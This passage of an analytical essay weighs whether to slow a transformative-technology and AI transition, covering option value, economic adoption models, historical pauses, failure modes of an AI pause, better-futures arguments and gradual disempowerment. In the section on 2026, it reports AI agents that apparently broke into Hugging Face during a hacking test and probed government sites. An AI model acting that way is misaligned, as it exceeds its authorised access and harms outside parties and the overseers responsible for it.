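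## What does going slowly buy, and when does it backfire?

People can use Binder's rule to work out how long to wait if the risk falls at a known rate. But people often slow down because they don't yet know how dangerous a technology is. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if the technology gets no safer, because they might learn enough to reject it.

### Waiting for information

Economists first worked this out for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry discussed a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Both analyses imply that planners will take irreversible steps too often if they replace uncertain benefits with their averages and ignore what they might learn later.

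Suppose a society can adopt a technology with an 80% chance of yielding +10 and a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 30. Waiting lowers the payoff by 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | +2 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 | +7 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 2 − 1 | +1 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting now, because +2 is better than nothing. But people who wait and learn the truth can decline the technology if it is harmful, which makes waiting worth 5 more. What people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more is called option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that amounts to

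option value = E[max(adopt, decline)] − max(E[adopt], E[decline])

where E means the expected value. The first term is the value of finding out and then choosing, which is 8 here. The second is the value of choosing before finding out, which is 2. The difference is 6, and subtracting the cost of waiting leaves 5. Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk. The society in the example cares only about averages.

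As Fisher points out, postponing a decision has this value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If the probability of learning the truth during the wait is ℓ, waiting is worth 1 + 6ℓ, which is better than adopting now if ℓ is above one in six. So a fairly unreliable research programme can justify a delay, but a pause without any research can't, at least not on these grounds.

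The case for waiting depends just as much on irreversibility. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after losing 3 instead of 30, adopting now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3, or 7.4, and waiting would no longer be the better choice.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. Saphores and Carr modelled a similar choice about pollution and found no simple case for waiting when uncertainty was small, while the best policy when it was large enough was to cut emissions immediately. Slowing a technological transition involves the same conflict, because some people will die before the benefits arrive, and society remains exposed to any state risk the technology would have removed.

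There is little evidence about how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study which found that option value justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These results suggest that option value can be anything from a minor correction to most of the estimated value.

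### Why greater promise can mean slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster begins at an unpredictable date, and every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become. Some of those sectors can switch back, but others cannot.

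Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming. In the paper's main example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that does come takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should use the new technology when

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − α)Q<sub>N</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

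The left side is the extra output the sector gets this year, where Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck:

- μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
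- The bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the output of the new one.
- Dividing by the discount rate, ρ, minus a growth rate, g, converts a growing yearly loss into a single present value.

Sectors with little potential for damage pass this test early, while dangerous ones need more quiet years first. This is why the best adoption path is gradual. In the example, both technologies start at the same quality, the old one improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and half of the sectors would be stuck. Solving the inequality for two growth rates gives these adoption dates:

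| Yearly damage in a disaster, as a multiple of output | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| 3 | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| 5 | Year 43 | Year 59 |

When a new technology improves faster, the safest sectors should adopt it sooner, because it overtakes the old one sooner. Other sectors should wait longer, because the faster-improving technology can do more damage if it goes wrong. More of its benefits also come in later years, so a society that starts late misses a smaller share of them. Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed has the same structure.

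The result holds only if the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output from the technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. If its size is unknown, any chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that the new technology keeps improving on schedule even if nobody uses it, which reduces what is lost by waiting. The model therefore supports slow deployment but doesn't show that people should slow development. If developers need customers' money or experience to make progress, delaying deployment would sacrifice more benefits than the model implies. The model also assumes modest growth. Its new technology adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, which is far slower than the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

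Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong sectors first. Their example is AI that spreads disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on the technology would delay adoption in every sector without correcting the order. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen could both delay adoption there and correct the order.

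### Learning by using the technology

In this model, evidence about the danger arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology and so learn nothing about them by waiting.

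The numbers from the first example can illustrate his model. Suppose people can use the technology for two periods, each yielding +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is still 20%, and there is no discounting. People can also choose to adopt it in only some places. Under learning by doing, the chance of noticing a real harm in the first period equals the share of places that have adopted the technology.

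| How people find out about harm | Best first step if they can withdraw it | Best first step if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt everywhere (worth 10) | Adopt in two thirds of places (4.7) |
| Tests that detect a real harm half the time | Adopt everywhere (7) | Wait (5) |
| They don't find out | Adopt everywhere (4) | Adopt everywhere (4) |

Waiting is best in only one of the six cases, when adoption is irreversible and laboratory tests are informative. If people can learn only through use and can't reverse adoption, they should compromise by starting with part of the economy.

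Learning by doing can even justify adopting a technology that looks bad on average. If the chance of harm were 30%, the technology would lose 2 per period. But adopting it everywhere for one period, and withdrawing it if it proved harmful, would be worth −2 + 0.7 × 10, or 5. This works as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. (Gans's draft prints a formula that would put the limit at 67%, but his own expression for the expected value gives 40%.)

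How we can learn about a harm depends on what kind of harm it is. Laboratory testing works for drugs and building materials because they behave much the same outside the laboratory. Gans thinks it works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A school trial might show that AI makes assessment harder and students less motivated, but miss the new ways of learning that would develop over several years.

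Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and correct. His argument for speed doesn't carry over to extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. People might still learn from using weaker versions of a dangerous technology, if those versions have the same faults. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial. If it requires a trial, the regulator then uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

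### Two historical slowdowns

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut, but he held off after colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared hazards did not appear.

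The scientists had a specific question to answer, people working on it and a way to resume the experiments, and the delay seems to have done little harm. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978. Asilomar is good evidence that a short pause need not become permanent. The experiments may have been safe all along, though, so it is poor evidence that the pause prevented a disaster. It was also an unusually easy case, because few laboratories were involved and hardly any commercial money was at stake. Even so, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme in the same years.

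The slowdown in nuclear power lasted much longer and had much worse consequences. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s but had almost stopped by the end of the decade, because costs had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and regulators had tightened their rules. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 strengthened public opposition, and power companies burned coal and gas instead.

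*Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with about 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill roughly 200 people annually. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) calculated that if reactors had continued to spread and get cheaper as they did in the early years, they could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015.

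The 9.5 million figure is the top of his range, and it rests on a very favourable guess about what would have happened without the slowdown. Caution was only one reason for the slowdown, and more reactors might have meant more accidents or more countries with material for bombs. But even a small fraction of that figure would far exceed the deaths usually attributed to reactor accidents. A society can therefore make itself less safe by holding back a technology with visible dangers while it keeps using one whose victims are hard to identify.

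The nuclear case doesn't show that nuclear power should have developed faster from the start. Gans cites Bryan (2017), which found that military needs strongly influenced the early choice of reactor designs, at the expense of safety and efficiency. A slower start might have left time for better designs, and so perhaps for more reactors in the end. Neither case involved a serious risk of extinction, so both are more useful for judging how pauses work than for deciding how much safety is worth.

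### How a pause can fail

The option-value calculation assumes that everyone waits and that waiting has no side effects. Bostrom lists fourteen ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse, besides delaying the benefits.

A pause can backfire if it comes too early. Researchers would have little to study, and people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If a campaign for a pause fails and no catastrophe follows, the public may also stop listening to its warnings.

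A pause can also fail because people evade it. Developers might continue in secret, or comply only formally with rules that raise costs without reducing the main dangers. Countries that sign a treaty might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating.

If careful developers stop, less scrupulous companies or less cooperative governments may take the lead. Exempting national security work from a pause would move research from civilian laboratories to military ones, which are less open and more interested in destructive uses. Even calling for a pause could intensify an arms race by convincing governments that the technology is decisive.

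Another danger is a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose a government bans the training of large AI systems for five years, but the computing power that a given budget can buy doubles every year. When the ban ends, developers can use 32 times as much computing power as before for the same money. Without the ban, they would have taken five smaller steps, and other people would have had time to adapt to each one.

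A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. It could happen even without weakness of will. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades, each new group of leaders will have a good reason to postpone. This failure does the most damage to the case for option value, because a pause that becomes a permanent ban removes the choice it was supposed to keep open.

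Governments could prevent some of these failures by enforcing the pause strictly, but the enforcement system they build might outlast the emergency. A worldwide authority that can inspect every large computer could be a step towards totalitarian rule. If that rule became permanent, the pause would itself have caused an existential catastrophe.

The remaining items on the list are mostly political and economic. A pause could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to each other, and it would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI might reduce. Campaigning could radicalise some supporters, or provoke AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

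Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, so his list of fourteen items isn't in itself a strong argument against pausing. The list is most useful for comparing different kinds of pause. He is most favourable to one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks leads are currently only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of militarisation and of becoming permanent. An international ban could leave fewer places to evade it, but it would need the most enforcement and be the hardest to undo.

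### Replies from advocates of a pause

Some proposals already address these problems. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders, with governments stepping in if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which answers the objection that nobody would learn anything during a pause. But the plan depended on governments being able to act quickly too.

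Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want something much stronger. According to Bostrom, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) proposes a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Including hardware and algorithms would prevent most of the sudden jump. Their treaty would have no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

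These replies show how hard it is to avoid every failure at once. A short pause with a fixed end is unlikely to become permanent, but people may learn little from it, and a jump may follow. A ban on hardware and algorithms prevents the jump but requires more surveillance and is harder to lift.

Advocates of a pause can also point out that many of these outcomes could happen without one. Governments may militarise AI and race each other anyway, and a company that wins such a race could acquire as much power as any inspectorate. These outcomes therefore count against a pause only if it makes them more likely. They can add that people can usually lift a ban more easily than they can recall a technology that everyone depends on or that has escaped their control. This second argument seems right for a short pause by one developer, but less clearly so for a global ban that lasts for decades.

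A modest proposal from Bostrom avoids some of the difficulty. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Like the scientists at Asilomar, they would be pausing to solve particular problems, but they would have far more to gain by cheating than the scientists did.

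### The dispute over AI in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July, it found that a group of its AI agents had probably broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking abilities. It then halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training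 of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. These pauses were close to the kind Bostrom prefers, since a leading developer imposed them on itself. They also fit Gans's account of learning, because the faults were found when people ran the systems.

Others opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

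## Is survival enough, or must the surviving world be a good one?

A slower transition could be worthwhile even if it did nothing to prevent extinction. It might lead people to share power more widely, treat other beings better, or avoid making a bad arrangement permanent. In arguing for putting safety before speed, Bostrom counts such gains only when they are big enough to amount to avoiding an existential catastrophe.

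### Beckstead's adjustment

Bostrom later summed up his view in a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agrees that the far future matters most, but doesn't think the rule follows, because Bostrom compared preventing catastrophe with speeding up development but not with other ways of permanently changing the direction of development, which Beckstead calls trajectory changes.

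Writing the United States Constitution was a trajectory change, because the founders could easily have produced a different document. Inventing the light bulb was not, since someone else would have done it later. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but many smaller ones may be possible. Beckstead grants that extinction would be far worse than a flaw that made the future a millionth less good. But the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where effort will do the most good, which also depends on how hard the problem is and how many people are already working on it.

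Bostrom replied that his concept of existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes. He said the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. Beckstead's adjustment seems logically right, because avoiding catastrophe is one of several ways to improve a trajectory. Whether it should affect the pace of a transition depends on how much the surviving futures differ.

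### Multiplying survival by quality

In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published a series of essays arguing that they differ enormously. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the value of the future into two factors:

EV = S × F

S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless. F is the average value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve. MacAskill multiplies the two to get the future's expected value. In his example, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which are close to his own views, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as feasible whenever humanity survives would instead raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much.

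This ratio depends heavily on the starting numbers. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range from about 2, if S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, to 9,801, if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. Nobody could solve either problem completely, so it is more useful to compare small improvements. With MacAskill's numbers, an extra percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one of S.

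Because the formula multiplies the two factors, equal proportional gains are worth the same. The first row below uses MacAskill's numbers, and the others show what various delays might do:

| Effect of the delay | S | F | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Survival becomes more likely | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| The surviving world is better | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.096 |
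| The surviving world is better, but people face old dangers for longer | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.091 |
| Survival becomes more likely, but the surviving world is worse | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.072 |

Raising F from 0.10 to 0.12 is therefore worth as much as removing four fifths of the risk of catastrophe. It would justify giving up as much as a sixth of the future's length, or about 167,000 years out of a million. The more serious drawback of waiting is exposure to other dangers. Fifty extra years of a background hazard of 0.1% a year would lower S from 0.80 to about 0.76, and F would have to rise above 0.105 to make up for it.

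Part of the disagreement with Bostrom is about which futures count as failures. Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A world that achieved 5% of its potential would count as survival by this definition, but could be a catastrophe by Ord's, which sets the threshold at roughly 10%. One participant in *Against Maxipok*, a forum discussion, argued that most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would lose over 90% of the value, so people who follow Bostrom's rule are already trying to prevent them.

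### Why survivors might fall far short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on a restored Earth with very little animal suffering. They think even this might be only a small fraction as good as the best feasible future. The idea that survivors would waste nine tenths of their world's potential is surprising, because they could have millions of years to improve it.

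Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define a future's value as a fraction of the best feasible future's value. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, has a value of 1. Saying that common-sense utopia is worth 0.1 means it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would surely choose common-sense utopia over that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitive.

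One argument is that a single moral mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent world. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, which often even the victims did not see as wrong. Future people might own conscious digital minds as they now own software. They might fill the world with blissful machines, which would lose almost everything of value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. Or they might choose rich and varied human lives, which would waste most of their resources if only pleasure matters. The inhabitants of any of these worlds could be content, so the mistake might draw no complaints.

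Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, which is about 7% of the 0.48 or so reached by the best one in a thousand. A society that scored 0.8 on every factor would achieve only about a third of the maximum.

But nobody knows how many factors there are, and they may not be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also get other things right, which would raise the average. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, also objects that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result, although a future could be worse than nothing. The model shows how a low average could arise, but it isn't evidence that the average is low.

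Their other main argument is about scale. If using twice the resources equally well creates twice the value, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because it would leave the other reachable galaxies unused. Such a society could still be wonderful to live in. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future as barren just because it has a tiny fraction of the best one's value.

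### Does value have diminishing returns?

Perhaps a second galaxy of happy people adds less value than the first, and the billionth adds hardly any. A common-sense utopia might then be close to the maximum, and survival would be most of what matters. This would also explain why it seems mad to give up such a utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of something better and a near-certain chance of extinction.

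Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most versions of this view still make a near-best future hard to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain very many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over that small range, even a curve that eventually flattens is almost straight, so doubling what humanity adds would nearly double the value of its contribution.

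The limit might instead apply to humanity's own contribution. Suppose we add up good and bad things separately, with diminishing returns on each. In a civilisation spread across 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, one star system's worth of misery could then cancel much of the good, because the good has reached its limit and the bad has not. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, good futures become easy to reach, but a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million of happiness and one extra common-sense utopia would count as nearly ideal.

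These are real problems for the idea of a limit, but preferring near-certain extinction to utopia is at least as hard to believe. Someone might reasonably split their confidence, giving, say, one third to the view that common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future, and two thirds to views on which it is worth 0.8. The simplest way of averaging these views makes that utopia worth about 0.53. If all survivors reached it and S was 0.8, making survival certain would gain 0.11, and achieving the best future would gain 0.37. Improving quality could still gain more than improving survival, but only about 3.5 times as much instead of 36. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that other ways of averaging can give very different answers.

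### Would survivors converge on good aims?

Hardly any arrangement of metal will fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, even if few possible futures are excellent, future people might reach one from almost any starting point if they wanted to do whatever was best and could work out what that was.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt this. People today agree about the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who care about pleasure will want to build a very different world from people who care about achievement, even if their values lead to similar choices now. Past moral progress also owed much to oppressed groups speaking up for themselves, but chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

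More wealth may not make people much more generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Future AI advisers might correct many factual and logical errors, but a ruler who learned what was right could ignore it, or choose advisers who would never raise the subject.

The essay is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want to fill the universe with happy minds, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. Trade would fail if the groups wanted the same resources for incompatible purposes, or if some of them extracted concessions by threatening to create things that others consider terrible.

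MacAskill once thought that a surviving future would achieve less than 1% of its potential on average. These arguments moved him closer to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. His estimate rose at least fivefold without any new observations. An improvement from 0.10 to 0.12 would justify such a long delay, but that improvement is much smaller than his revision.

### Can anyone change the share on purpose?

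MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view. A laboratory can work on vaccines without waiting for other countries, but improving the rights of digital minds or the division of space would usually need new laws and often treaties. People also already want to survive. Using official American figures for the value of a life, Forethought calculates that the United States should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill all its citizens. There is no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well. Because of this neglect, early work might achieve a lot, but few people will help with it.

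In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter thought that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to destroy the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to preserve. This is a good practical reason to keep survival as the public aim of a treaty, even if the quality of the surviving world matters more in theory.

Efforts to ensure survival have their own weakness, because they make the most difference in badly run worlds. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 0.01. The average F is 0.10. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they save has an expected F of only 0.019. A delay that prevents a disaster without improving institutions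 may therefore achieve only about a fifth of what the simple formula implies.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for improving the future through delay is the "long reflection". In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to consider what kind of future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says it could be worth spending many centuries on this, though he doubts that anything like it will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate. His more recent term "viatopia" describes a society that could guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that is. In such a society, existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

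Ord's estimates of the reachable universe imply that a century without settling space would lose only about one part in 50 million of the galaxies now within reach. The benefit of waiting is less certain. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter argued that people who want to do whatever is best should come to agree more as they share information. But someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows could share everything they know and still disagree.

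Delay could also give patient people more influence, since they tend to save more and might have more children. But people with bad ideologies can be patient too. It may also be better to strike some bargains sooner. People of ordinary means might happily leave distant galaxies to others in return for comfort and security, but once they are rich enough to have all the comfort they can use, they may want the galaxies too.

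The economist Robin Hanson rejected the whole proposal in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He points out that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices about work, family and technology add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically undo. Preventing this for centuries would require a world government much more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to prefer it. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going, possibly forever.

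This is a strong objection to stopping all irreversible change, but Ord doesn't propose that. He says people can move forward before they finish reflecting, as long as they are confident enough about their general direction before each bold and irreversible step. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests measures of this kind, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that require governments to renew major treaties. It also suggests delaying artificial general intelligence to give people more time to deliberate, but such a delay would be much harder to enforce.

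Time to think is useful only if people use it well. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could fear moral error so much that it becomes meddling and paranoid, and stifles the freedom people need to discover their mistakes.

### How speed and delay can both concentrate power

A fast transition can turn a small lead into a decisive one. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a company or country six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of progress at the old pace. Its leaders might be able to lock in their rule before anyone else caught up.

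This would damage the future even if the new rulers meant well, because fewer moral views would be represented in the most important decisions. Suppose one person in a thousand would eventually reach the correct view and act on it. A ruling group of 100 people chosen at random would have less than a 10% chance of including one of them. If power were spread among a million people, about a thousand of them would reach that view and act on it, and they could trade with everyone else. This is one reason to prefer a coalition to a single winner. According to the summary of an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any one actor to do so.

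A slow transition can concentrate power too, since somebody has to enforce the delay. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from engineered diseases. It would also suppress cultural and moral diversity and lock in authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. Following Maxipok would mean choosing this government. But the future would be worth 99% as much as one in which people are both safe and free without the government, and only 95% as much with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

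These figures are invented, and a commenter in the *Against Maxipok* discussion fairly objected that one counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb. But the example does show why supporters of a delay should say how much their method of enforcing it would reduce F. A voluntary pause by one developer might not reduce F at all, but a permanent worldwide inspectorate could reduce F by more than it raised S.

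### Losing a good future slowly

A deliberate pace would not necessarily keep people in control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence through many small steps, without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Culture also depends on people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems took over these roles, these institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

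Each step could make sense to whoever took it. A firm that refused to replace its workers might lose business to one that did, and a country that kept human officials might fall behind its rivals. Losses of human influence would also reinforce each other. Businesses that no longer depended on human workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and citizens whose labour and taxes no longer mattered would find it harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could irreversibly lose their influence this way, which would be an existential catastrophe.

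No society has ever stopped needing most of its people, so this is mainly an argument about incentives. Countries that live off oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their governments often depend little on taxes and give citizens little say. But oil states still need soldiers and officials, and some oil states look after their citizens well.

A slower transition would give voters more elections in which to protect themselves while their work still gave them bargaining power. It would also give them more time to get used to each loss. Delay would help most if people used it to secure rights and incomes that didn't depend on their labour. Otherwise, it might only postpone the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions a similar danger, in which competition determines the future rather than anyone's choice. Even universal agreement about what is good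 wouldn't help if no one could act on it.

### What if the future is bad?

F has been positive in the calculations so far. If the future is likely to contain more suffering than good, F is negative, and survival makes things worse. With S at 0.80 and F at −0.05, the expected value is −0.04, and making survival certain would lower it to −0.05.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. A civilisation that treated digital minds the same way could spread such suffering much further. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a theoretical reason for pessimism. Suppose there is a limit to how good a future can be, which a happy society around one star almost reaches, but no limit to how bad suffering can make it. If all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable star systems were devoted to suffering, the result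 would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of that outcome would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

This is as fragile as any argument that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome, and Forethought uses it as an objection to the view that only good has a limit. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* gave a more practical reason for hope: beings who can end their lives are unlikely to go on living in misery in vast numbers. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten others. The argument also doesn't cover beings without that choice, such as farmed animals and possibly digital minds.

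If F is negative, a delay that only makes survival more likely does harm, while one that only postpones the bad future does some good by shortening it. A delay that makes the future better if people survive does good whether F is positive or negative. When S is 0.80, raising F by 0.02 gains 0.016, whether F rises from 0.10 to 0.12 or from −0.05 to −0.03. People who disagree about whether the future will be good on balance can therefore all support a delay to prevent governments from using threats of mass suffering, or to settle how to treat digital minds before anyone creates billions of them.

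## What did Keynes mean by "in the long run we are all dead"?

Most of the arguments so far judge the pace of a transition by the world it leads to. People who think this means looking too far ahead often quote the economist John Maynard Keynes: "in the long run we are all dead." The sentence comes from a chapter about money and prices in *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923).

Keynes was discussing the quantity theory of money, according to which doubling the amount of money in a country doubles its prices. He wrote the theory as

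n = p × (k + r × k′)

Here n is the amount of cash and p is the price level. People hold purchasing power k in cash and k′ in bank deposits, and banks keep a share r of deposits as cash. If k, k′ and r stay the same, prices must rise and fall in proportion to n.

Keynes agreed that this was probably true in the long run. He thought that if the United States had fixed the dollar at a value 10% lower after its Civil War, American prices in 1923 would simply have been 10% higher. But he called this long run "a misleading guide to current affairs", and added that in the long run we are all dead. He wrote that economists make their task "too easy, too useless" if all they can say during a storm is that the sea will eventually be calm.

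A few pages later, he used rough British figures to show what the long-run rule leaves out:

| | October 1920 | October 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (n) | £585 million | £504 million |
| Purchasing power held in cash (k) | 230 | 300 |
| Purchasing power held in deposits (k′) | 1,333 | 1,700 |
| Price level (October 1922 = 100) | 150 | 100 |

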